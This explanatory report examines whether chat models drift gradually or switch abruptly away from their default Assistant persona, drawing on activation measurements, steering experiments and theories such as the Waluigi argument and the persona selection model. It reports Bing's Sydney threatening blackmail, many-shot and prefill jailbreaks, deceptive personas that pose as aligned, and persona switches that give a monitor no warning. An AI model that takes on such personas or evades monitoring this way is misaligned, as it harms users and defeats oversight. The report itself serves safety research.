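# Do AI assistants drift gradually out of character or switch between personas? Evidence from model activations

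## What a persona is inside a model, and how drift differs from switching

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Much of that text records people speaking, in novels, interviews and forum arguments, so the model learns to predict what many different characters would write. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until by default it writes as one helpful character, which researchers call the Assistant. The AI company Anthropic likens this to choosing one character from a huge cast and placing it centre stage. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that someone who talks to an AI assistant is in effect talking to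 something like a character in a story that the model generates.

A persona is a character whose traits show in a model's output. A pre-trained model will keep writing as a ghost if it is given the first lines of the ghost's diary. A chat model will answer a question about how to fill in a tax form as the Assistant.

Chat models sometimes stop acting as the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes two cases. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego named Sydney, declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and xAI's Grok for a time called itself "MechaHitler". This report calls any such move away from the Assistant a departure. A departure could be a drift, in which the model moves in small steps through intermediate states, or a switch, in which it changes from one persona to another with little or no time in between. The difference matters for catching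 departures early, because a monitor can follow a drift as it happens but may have nothing to detect before a switch.

Published work often doesn't distinguish drift from switching. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) defines "persona drift" as a tendency to move gradually away from the personality that a provider specified. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, applies the same term to a group of models, some of which changed almost immediately and others only after tens of steps. A paper's use of "drift" is therefore not evidence that the change was gradual.

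### Activations, directions and steering

To predict the next token, a model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Researchers treat each list, which holds thousands of numbers, as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The point's location depends partly on the character the model is playing.

To see how a character can be found in a model's activations, suppose each activation consists of two numbers instead of thousands. A researcher tells the model to play a pirate, asks it a list of questions and averages the activations over all the answers, which gives (1, 2). Repeating the questions with the model playing a consultant gives an average of (7, 10). Subtracting the pirate average from the consultant average gives (6, 8), an arrow that points from the pirate to the consultant. Scaled to a length of 1, the arrow becomes (0.6,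 0.8), which researchers call a direction. The researcher averages because any single answer also reflects its topic and wording. Over many answers to the same questions, the effects of topic and wording roughly cancel, leaving the difference between the two characters.

An activation's projection is how far it lies along a direction. It equals the sum of each number in the activation times the matching number in the direction. The pirate average has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the consultant average has 12.2. A new answer whose activation is (4, 6) has a projection of 7.2, exactly halfway between them. But an answer at (8, 3) also has a projection of 7.2, though it is far from the line between the two characters. Very different personas can have the same projection because it reduces a position to one number.

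In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged activations in this way for 275 characters in three open models. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of those role-played characters to the model's default Assistant activation. A high projection on it means that the model is close to its default, while a low one means that the model is doing something else but doesn't identify what. Lu and colleagues note that *angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that had just played the demon answered harmful questions more often. A model could therefore switch completely from angel to demon with little change in its projection.

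Other directions represent single traits, which Anthropic calls persona vectors. To find the vector for sycophancy (insincere flattery), an automated pipeline generates prompts that elicit flattering answers and prompts that elicit plain ones, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In two small open models, Anthropic found that a trait's vector became active before the model started its response, so measuring it then predicted which character the response would have.

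Researchers use steering to test whether a direction influences behaviour or merely accompanies it. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it was an economist, and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered as the Assistant, describing itself as a language model developed at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo amid the ebb and flow of markets. When they steered it further, it wrote a short, cryptic sermon about going out to find the answer and be free.

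### The projection, the probability and the single reply

A departure from the persona can show up in the internal projection, in the probability of some behaviour (such as claiming to be human) given the conversation so far, or in the reply the user sees. The model produces that reply by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. People often conflate these three measures when they argue about drift and switching.

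The projection and the model's behaviour need not change at the same pace. For example, the projection might fall by one unit a turn, from 10 to 0, with an S-shaped curve linking it to the probability that the model claims to be human. If the curve is fairly steep, that probability might be 2% when the projection is 7, 12% at 6, 50% at 5, 88% at 4 and 98% at 3. Nearly all of the change in behaviour then happens within four turns, although the projection has fallen steadily throughout. The change can look even more abrupt to a user, because at a probability of 12% most replies still come from the Assistant and only an occasional one claims to be human. A user who gets that reply will report that the model suddenly changed, which is correct as a description of the reply.

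Conversely, a one-line instruction to play an angel moves the projection a long way in a single turn but may hardly change the probability of a harmful answer. So a claim that a model "jumped" or "slid" is incomplete without the quantity that changed, and we can infer little about the other quantities from evidence about one.

### What drift and switching each predict

The plainest difference between drift and switching is whether the model passes through intermediate states. If a model drifts from the Assistant to a mystic, its projection should move through intermediate values over several turns. If it switches, its projection should be near the Assistant's usual value on one turn and near the mystic's on the next. This distinction depends on the timescale, because a model that drifted over 200 tokens within a single long reply would appear to switch if its projection were measured only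 once per turn.

Drift and switching should also look different across a hundred conversations, compared at the turn where their average projection has fallen halfway. Under drift, most of the conversations should lie near the middle, and each reply should be a blend, with an intermediate character. Under switching, about half should still be with the Assistant and half should have left, with few in the middle. The replies would then be a mixture, in which each belongs fully to one character or another and only the set as a whole looks intermediate. A stricter test is to stop one conversation at a given turn and draw the next reply a hundred times, so that differences in history cannot produce the spread. Blends do exist in some settings. When Lu and colleagues had a second model grade role-play, one of the three grades was for replies in which the model still identified itself as an AI but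 showed some attributes of the role. However, those replies followed a direct instruction to play a part, and a model might pass from one persona to another in a long conversation without producing a blend.

Drift and switching also predict different carry-over, which is the effect of earlier turns beyond that of the latest user message. A drifting model starts each turn roughly where the last one left it. If a researcher inserts the same bland question after turn 3 in one copy of a conversation and after turn 9 in another, the drifting model's later answer should be further from the Assistant, by an amount that reflects the six turns between. A model that switches should give much the same answer at both points unless it switched between them, in which case the two answers should be very different. A model with no carry-over fits neither account well. It responds only to the latest message,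 so a user whose messages grow steadily stranger will get steadily stranger replies. The trace would look exactly like drift, but the model would answer the bland question as the Assistant at both turn 3 and turn 9.

Drift and switching also differ in how much warning a monitor could give. Under drift, the projection passes through a middle range before the behaviour turns bad, so an alarm set in that range leaves some turns in which to act. Under switching, a conversation that is about to go wrong has the same kind of projection as one that never will. A monitor might still be useful, because switches may be more likely in certain kinds of conversation, but it could only estimate the chance of a switch, not predict when one would happen.

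### How an average turns jumps into a slope

Suppose ten conversations each start with a projection of 1 and fall to 0 in a single jump, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2, and so on up to turn 10. Their mean falls by 0.1 each turn, from 0.9 after the first turn to 0 after the tenth. A chart of the mean would show steady drift, even though every conversation switched in a single turn.

The spread across conversations distinguishes switching from drift. After turn 5, five conversations are at 1 and five at 0, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If all ten had drifted together, it would be zero. A chart of means omits this spread, and the best-known curves in the field are charts of means. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations for each type of topic, averaged the activations at each turn, and projected the averages onto the Assistant Axis. According to Anthropic's summary,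 therapy-style and philosophical conversations made the models "steadily drift away", but either drift or switching would produce a steadily declining average.

The projection for each turn is also an average, taken over all the tokens of the reply. If a model writes half an answer as the Assistant and half as a mystic, the projection for that turn falls in the middle, so a switch partway through the reply looks like a blend of the two personas.

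Researchers who study learning met this problem long ago. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts an early warning from the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe two ways laboratories made animal learning look slower than it is. They averaged across animals that learned at different times, and they averaged over whole training sessions, which hid fast improvements within a day. Their remedy is to align the animals by the trial on which each reached a set level of performance, instead of by the first day of training, and only then average. The same method could work for conversations, but aligning noisy traces by when each crosses a threshold will make the change look slightly more abrupt, even if every trace is gradual, because a trace tends to cross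 the threshold during a random dip.

### How a pass/fail score turns a slope into a jump

Scoring can cause the opposite error, making a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) described this problem in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which examined whether language models gain abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. Suppose a task counts as passed only if all *L* tokens of the answer are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the tokens are roughly independent, it passes with probability of about *p* to the power *L*. For a 20-token answer, as *p* rises from 70% to 80% to 90% to 99%, the pass rate goes from under 0.1% to about 1%, then 12%, then 82%.

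Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on real models. OpenAI's GPT-3 family seemed to abruptly acquire the ability to do arithmetic when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

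Persona research relies heavily on scores of this kind, usually from a second language model that acts as judge. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow bad examples. They point out that researchers have no smooth, calibrated measure of alignment. By the convention they follow, the judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence, and a reply counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. If the alignment scores of all replies fell gradually and together from 50 to 10, the share counted as misaligned would stay at zero until the scores passed 30, then jump to 100%.

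Some jumps may not be artefacts of measurement. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that sudden abilities "evaporate" under other measures, and objects that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very demanding threshold for what counted as emergent in part of their analysis. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a more constructive reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small models to do addition, changing only the random starting point and the size of the model. At many sizes the runs fell into two clumps, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success while the mean rose much more smoothly, because the share of runs in each clump was changing. The clumps remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing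 score with a continuous measure of error.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model. They reset part of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on a mix containing 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of the resulting models had near 0% accuracy, and the other scored at or above the 25% that guessing would give. To confirm the split on a continuous measure, they used Hartigan's dip test, which finds the single-humped distribution closest to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. A gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They compared separate training runs, so their result doesn't show what happens within a conversation. But the same test, applied to the projections of a hundred replies drawn at the same point in a conversation, would help tell a mixture from a blend without a pass mark.

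### Ramps and steps in animals and neurons

Researchers outside AI have tried to settle whether change is gradual or abrupt by fitting rival models to individual runs, and have found it difficult. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the smooth learning curve is largely a product of group averaging and that individual animals often improve abruptly. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed their suggestion of fitting a curve to each animal's record. He found that rats often began to respond late but then improved rather gradually, a pattern fitted equally well by a model in which a hidden strength grows smoothly and the animal responds once it passes a threshold. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, studied 40 neurons in macaques that were judging the direction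 of moving dots. Averaged over trials, the firing rates ramped up or down. They fitted the single trials with a ramp model, in which the rate moves noisily towards a bound, and a step model, in which it jumps once at a random time. The step model did better for 31 of the 40 neurons. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, replied that the comparison was unfair, because a step could come at any time while a ramp had to start at a fixed moment. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, then gave the ramp model a more flexible form. It accounted for about as many neurons as the step model, though many of the fitted ramps were so noisy that the distinction between ramps and steps became less clear. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues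 (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once and projected their joint activity onto a single direction, much as Lu and colleagues do with activations. Within single decisions they saw a meandering path, as gradual accumulation of noisy evidence predicts.

For a chat model, the equivalent is to fit each conversation separately, once with a gradual decline and once with a single jump between two levels, and compare the fits. The neuron dispute suggests letting the decline start at any turn. A user may talk about code for six turns before saying anything that pulls the model away from the Assistant, and a ramp forced to start at turn 1 would then fit worse than a step even if the later decline were gradual. Even with a free starting point, the comparison may be inconclusive. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity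 modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* reports that about half of its single trials fitted a ramp better and half a step. Conversations are also short. Those that Lu and colleagues simulated had at most 15 turns, which leaves few points for fitting either curve. However, researchers studying an open model can rerun the same conversation from the same turn as many times as they need, which neuroscientists cannot do with a trial.

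## Theoretical arguments for jumps and for gradual change

Several theories of how language models play characters have implications for whether models leave character gradually. These theories all start from the observation that what comes next in a text depends on who is speaking, and the text so far rarely makes that clear.

### Many possible speakers

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus described a pre-trained model as a simulator and the characters in its output as simulacra. On this view, the model governs everything a character does without having the character's aims, roughly as the laws of physics govern a person. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A chatbot is closer to an improviser than to an actor who knows the part in advance. At any moment many characters are consistent with the conversation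 so far, and each new line makes some of them more likely and others less likely.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their argument with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot's character is likewise never fixed, and that the text only narrows the range of possible characters.

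Whether this produces drift or switching depends on how strongly each message favors one persona over another. Suppose only two speakers are possible, the Assistant at 99% and a mystic at 1%, and each strange exchange is three times as likely if the speaker is the mystic. By Bayes' rule, each exchange triples the odds on the mystic, so its probability rises gradually from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21%, 45%, 71%, 88% and 96% over seven exchanges. If the user instead opens with a message that is 2,187 (3⁷) times as likely in a conversation with the mystic, the probability jumps from 1% to 96% at once. Researchers have since built a Bayesian model of persona change along these lines.

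Writing one token at a time also pushes each reply towards one character or another, because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. At the fourth exchange above, the mystic has a probability of 45%, but if the first sentence of the reply happens to be mystical, it becomes further evidence for the mystic, and the rest of the reply will probably be mystical too. Sampling the reply a hundred times should therefore give about 45 mystical replies and 55 ordinary ones, rather than a hundred blends of the two. A later statement of the view, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), likewise describes conversations as branching paths that a user can rewind and run differently.

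The theory doesn't specify how finely to divide the characters, however, which weakens its prediction of a mixture. A half-mystical assistant is also a possible character, and if the model gives it a high probability, the replies will be blends. Shanahan and colleagues also take no position on whether a model represents characters explicitly, and they concentrate on pre-trained models. Their account is about which text is likely, so it doesn't firmly predict how activations move.

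### The Waluigi argument

In 2023, Cleo Nardo turned the role-play view into an argument for sudden and permanent change. The "Waluigi effect" is named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. The argument has four steps.

1. A developer describes or trains a well-behaved character, the luigi. Everything the luigi does is also consistent with a waluigi, a character with opposite values who is pretending. Fiction is full of such characters, so the model gives them some probability.
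2. A polite reply does little to rule out the waluigi, because a pretender is polite too.
3. A hostile reply rules out the luigi, because a truly polite character would never write it.
4. The model can therefore go from luigi to waluigi but not back, and a long enough conversation will make the change at some point.

Nardo described waluigis as attractor states and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example. In the published conversations, the chatbot turned from polite to hostile and did not become polite again.

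Commenters soon pointed out, with a small calculation, that the last step doesn't follow from the others. If the luigi always behaves well, the waluigi behaves well half the time, and each starts with a probability of 50%, then every good reply doubles the odds that the character is the luigi. After ten good replies, the waluigi's probability is 1 in 1,025, and the chance that the next reply is bad has fallen from 25% to about 0.05%. Over an endless conversation, the chance of ever seeing a bad reply is 50%, which is the probability that the character was a waluigi from the start. Nardo accepted that the change isn't inevitable.

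The argument partly holds if the model's memory is limited. If the model could see only the last ten replies, the waluigi's probability could never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a bad reply would eventually come, after about 2,000 replies on average. But current models can take in far more text than that. A waluigi that misbehaves less often is harder to rule out. If it misbehaved in 1% of its replies, it would still have a probability of 27% after a hundred good ones, but it would also do little harm in any given conversation.

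The argument depends most on the premise in step 3 that a well-behaved character would *never* write the bad reply. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the luigi's replies is bad, and one in ten of the waluigi's. A bad reply then multiplies the odds on the waluigi by 100, and each good reply divides them by 1.11, so about 44 good replies would cancel one bad one. A bad reply still shifts the odds far more than a good one, but the change is permanent only if the luigi's probability of writing a bad reply is exactly zero.

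There are good reasons to think it isn't zero. Stories also contain heroes who pose as villains, and gruff characters who turn out to be kind. Developers can train on conversations in which the Assistant makes a mistake, corrects itself and carries on, which would teach the model that a lapse is compatible with being the Assistant. The Bing examples are poor evidence here because people shared the alarming conversations and often kept provoking the chatbot after it turned hostile.

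Evidence of recovery would count against the argument, and researchers have recorded a role-play conversation that returned to the Assistant. A defender can answer that the returned Assistant is only the waluigi pretending again, but if every good reply can be a pretence, no single reply can refute the argument. A fairer test would compare conversations that went wrong and recovered with conversations of the same length that never went wrong, and count bad replies from then on. If the waluigi is still there, the recovered conversations should go wrong much more often. A second test would plot the chance of a first bad reply against the number of good replies before it. In the simple calculation this chance falls, while Nardo's original claim holds only if it stays above some positive minimum.

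Nardo also claimed that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to Nardo, argues that this shouldn't happen for simple properties when the training data already contains both the property and its opposite, because the model could already produce either one and further training only makes one more likely. Comparing a model before and after post-training could settle this, but it would give evidence about how often models switch to the opposite property, not how suddenly.

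### The persona selection model

The persona selection model extends the role-play view to post-trained models. In Marks and colleagues' account, pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, including competing hypotheses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then acts as evidence. If the Assistant answers input *x* with output *y*, hypotheses that predicted *y* gain weight and the others lose it. Post-training leaves a narrower distribution over Assistant personas, which the text of each conversation narrows further.

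Much of the evidence they cite concerns surprising effects of training. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then responded in German when told that it was Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Both results make sense if training changes the model's picture of a character instead of teaching isolated habits.

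Other evidence comes from behaviour that probably nobody trained deliberately. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers have also found internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to a concept) that the Assistant shares with other characters. One in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads a story about someone facing one. Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant Axis already exists in pre-trained models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

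A commenter on the post objected that most of this is explanation after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have explained the opposite result, where training on insecure code didn't make models broadly malicious. One author replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness, because the model inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The commenter has a point that predictions made in advance would be more convincing. The bird names are harder to explain away, since few people other than 19th-century writers use them. Still, nearly all of this evidence is about where the Assistant comes from and how training changes it, and it shows little about how a model moves between personas within a conversation.

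The theory's formal statement doesn't require a choice from a fixed set of personas, although the word "selection" suggests one. Anthropic's shorter summary, *persona selection model*, describes post-training as refining and fleshing out the Assistant, which sounds more like adjustment than choice. The theory leaves open whether the hypotheses are distinct characters or differ by degree. If they are a few distinct characters, such as a helpful assistant and a saboteur, new evidence will mostly change the odds between them, and replies should form a mixture, with each reply coming from one character. If they differ by degree, for example in how sarcastic the Assistant is, the whole distribution can shift gradually, and each reply should be a blend.

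Marks and colleagues also give examples that could support either view. In a many-shot jailbreak, a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests until the model does the same. They explain this as accumulating evidence that the Assistant complies with everything, which could be gradual. But they also note that a few words can be enough. If someone begins the Assistant's reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", the model tends to continue in the same way.

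Some departures from the Assistant persona don't lead to another persona. A chat model asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times can eventually start producing text that resembles its pre-training data. When a user's whole message was a code placeholder (the word "prompt" in curly brackets), Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. Marks and colleagues read this as the model continuing code instead of a conversation. This wasn't drift, because the Assistant was absent from the first token, and it wasn't a switch between two personas either.

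### How much of the behaviour the persona explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant is enough to predict the system's behavior. They describe a range of possibilities, from a "shoggoth" (an alien creature), in which the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, to an "operating system", in which the model runs the simulation neutrally and only the characters have goals.

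An intermediate possibility is that post-training might create a router, a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. In the paper's example, a model has two personas, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and change to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The second solution would be a full switch, triggered by a topic with no buildup beforehand. A monitor looking for signs of deception might find none, because Bob doesn't know the answer.

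They also consider that the model may be simulating a whole story with the Assistant in it. A story like *Breaking Bad*, in which a decent man becomes corrupt over several seasons, would produce drift, while one like *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a sleeper agent acts on a signal, would produce a switch. In either case, an accurate reading of the Assistant's character early in the conversation would not be enough to predict the change.

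One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the boundary between the Assistant and everything else is not sharp. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pre-trained model typically gave the two results about the same probability. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues say that several of their views can explain this, including one in which the Assistant's traits carry over into other characters. If so, a model that has left the Assistant character might keep some of its traits, which makes intermediate characters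 more plausible.

### An Assistant with details missing

The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers never properly wrote the character they asked models to play. They specified a few traits, chiefly helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about AI. Anthropic's staff similarly concede in *assistant axis*, their summary of the Assistant Axis research, that even the people who shape the Assistant don't fully know who it is.

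If that is right, the Assistant is better thought of as a region than a point. A model may move some way within the region as a conversation supplies missing details, and a measure of distance from the average Assistant would count this movement as a departure even though no trained trait had changed. In comments on the essay, nostalgebraist gives refusals as an example. A reader would know in advance that a well-written character would refuse, but whether a current model's character goes along with a borderline request can depend on the particular sample.

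Missing details could also cause jumps. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* noted that many different characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave acceptably throughout training. These characters would act the same in familiar situations and differ only in situations that training never covered. A model might then appear to change persona when a conversation first reached such a situation, although its character had been uncertain from the beginning.

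Developers could test this argument by checking whether a fuller description makes replies to the same prompt more alike, as it should, especially on unusual topics. Another reader of *the void* suggested that Claude may already benefit from this, because Anthropic trains it against a written constitution that describes a richer character. That is plausible, but a model's character also depends on the amount of training and the data used, so comparing two companies' models wouldn't isolate the effect. Developers would have to put the same model through training twice, once with a sparse description and once with a full one.

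### What persists between turns

The model itself doesn't change during an ordinary chat, although Nardo's "attractor" and the everyday phrase "stuck in a persona" both suggest that it does. Whatever carries over from one turn to the next must be in the text, because a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes its activations from the transcript, including the tokens that the system drew at random. The same model given the same transcript computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chat systems often store activations to save time, but these are copies of what the model would compute again from the text.

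Shanahan and colleagues note that in a game of 20 questions, a model can stick to its chosen object if it writes the object in a hidden monologue. This works only while the system keeps the monologue in the text that the model receives. A model can stick to a persona in the same way, under the same condition.

An attractor is therefore a property of the loop in which the model writes a reply, the user responds, and the model reads the whole transcript before writing again. The transcript only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state, but some summary of it can, such as the projection on the Assistant Axis or the character of the next reply.

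A toy model shows how the loop can behave. Departure runs from 0 (the Assistant) to 10 (a mystic), half of each turn's departure carries over to the next, and the user's strange messages add 2 each turn. The conversation settles at 4, since half of 4 plus 2 is 4. If the user goes back to ordinary questions, the departure falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The user's messages therefore set a single resting point, 4 for strange messages and 0 for ordinary ones, and the conversation drifts towards it.

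Now suppose that the model's replies reinforce themselves, so that departures below 5 shrink and departures above 5 grow. Let *d* be the departure, and let the ratio of *d* to 10 − *d* square itself each turn. Over three turns, a conversation at 4 goes to 3.1, 1.6 and 0.4, while one at 6 goes to 6.9, 8.4 and 9.6. There are now two attractors, at 0 and 10, and a small difference near 5 determines which one a conversation approaches. The conversation still takes several turns to get close and passes through intermediate values. Evidence of attractors is therefore not evidence of switching, because a model that responds smoothly to its text can also produce two separate groups of conversations.

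Recovery then requires the text that supports the Assistant to outweigh the text that supports the other character, and the model itself needs no repair. A user can add new text or delete the turns where things went wrong. Deletion should work better, because all the earlier text still influences the model when new text is added. If the strange persona persists after a change of subject, the cause could be the user's earlier messages or the model's own replies.

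Replaying a transcript can help separate these possibilities. Running the same model over a saved conversation reproduces its activations at every turn, so a researcher can measure a departure from character long after it happened. But the replies in a replay are fixed, so the activations no longer affect what the model says next, and the replay can't show whether the model would have recovered from a disturbance. To test that, the researcher has to change something, such as one of the model's replies, and let the conversation continue from there.

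Starting a new chat removes the transcript, which also ends the departure from character. nostalgebraist calls current models amnesiacs for this reason. The departure can carry over if a product inserts text from before, such as notes from earlier chats or a summary of a long session. If it persisted without any such text, the cause would have to be something else, such as a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or further training.

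### What each view predicts

The theories differ most clearly on what should happen just before an assistant leaves its character. If the Waluigi argument is right, a monitor that reads only the replies should detect almost nothing, because a persona pretending to be the Assistant gives replies as good as the real Assistant's. On the role-play view, sampling a reply to the same prompt many times should produce a few out-of-character answers before they become common. The persona selection model fits almost any pattern until someone specifies which personas are in the distribution and how far apart they are.

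| | Intermediate states | A hundred replies drawn at the same turn | Carry-over | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play view | Yes, if evidence builds up slowly; no, if one message is decisive | Usually a mixture | From the whole transcript | A growing minority of out-of-character replies |
| Waluigi argument | None | A mixture of good replies and openly bad ones | Strong after one bad reply | Almost none in the replies |
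| Persona selection model | Depends on whether personas differ in kind or by degree | A mixture or blends, for the same reason | From the whole transcript, on top of training | Possible if activations reflect the changing odds |
| Under-specified Assistant | Movement within the range of possible Assistants, with jumps in unfamiliar situations | Widely varied, even early on | From details that earlier replies made up | Varied replies to one prompt, before any change in the average |

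## The Assistant Axis measured over conversations

Testing these theories requires measuring what happens inside a model as a conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues published the most extensive measurements of this kind in January 2026. They built the Assistant Axis from single answers and then used it to follow thousands of longer conversations, so what the conversation results mean depends on how they built the axis.

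### Building the axis

The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (27, 32 and 70 billion parameters). With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They asked every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. To get 1,200 responses from the default Assistant, they asked the same questions under four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no instruction.

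Models don't always play the role they are given, so a second language model judged whether each response played it fully, partly or not at all, and Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that didn't play it. They averaged the activations from full and partial performances separately, so *robot* could have one average for replies wholly in character and another for replies in which the model still called itself an AI. They call these averages role vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 of them. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and most of the analysis uses activations from the middle layer.

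They then looked for the main differences between the role vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, far fewer than if the characters differed in hundreds of unrelated ways.

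The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It had characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as *swarm* to individuals such as *teenager*, but Gemma's was rather different.

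Lu and colleagues calculated these components from the role vectors alone, then located the default Assistant among them. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. The method did not guarantee this result, because the main difference between roles such as ghosts and reviewers could have had nothing to do with the Assistant.

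The Assistant Axis comes from a simpler calculation, the average default activation minus the average activation for all the fully played roles. It points in much the same direction as the first component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component won't pick out the Assistant-like roles in every model. It didn't clearly do so in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model.

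The axis doesn't depend much on the choice of roles and questions, but it does depend on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen with only 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. When they built it separately in 30 other languages, its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise explains only a small part of that gap. Qwen's ordinary replies in all 30 languages also had lower projections on the English axis than its English replies did. If a user switched from English to Swahili mid-conversation, the projection would probably drop at once, even if the model were still acting as the Assistant.

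### What a middle position means

The roles are spread along the axis, with *generalist* and *interpreter* close to the Assistant and many others further away, so a drifting model could pass through intermediate positions. But a model in the middle may also have switched completely to a character that is moderately unlike the Assistant. The map also can't show whether single replies fill the gaps between roles, because each role vector is an average of up to 1,200 responses.

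A conversation's subject can also affect the projection. In 18,777 assistant replies that Lu and colleagues took from real chats, the components that distinguish personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. They think the rest probably reflects content and wording. When they built the axis, they cancelled most of this effect by asking every role the same questions, but nothing cancels it in an ordinary conversation. A gentle reply to a bereaved user may have a lower projection than a reply about databases, even though the same helpful character wrote both. Steering shows that the axis influences which character a model plays, but a movement along the axis could still have a cause other than a change of character.

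### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues had language models play the users in conversations on four subjects: coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussion about AI. They wrote five user profiles for each subject, such as a perfectionist graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when no therapist is available. Another model invented 20 topics per profile, which made 100 conversations per subject, each lasting up to 15 turns. Three models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) each played the users in a full set, so that no single model's habits would determine the result. The model under study had no system prompt.

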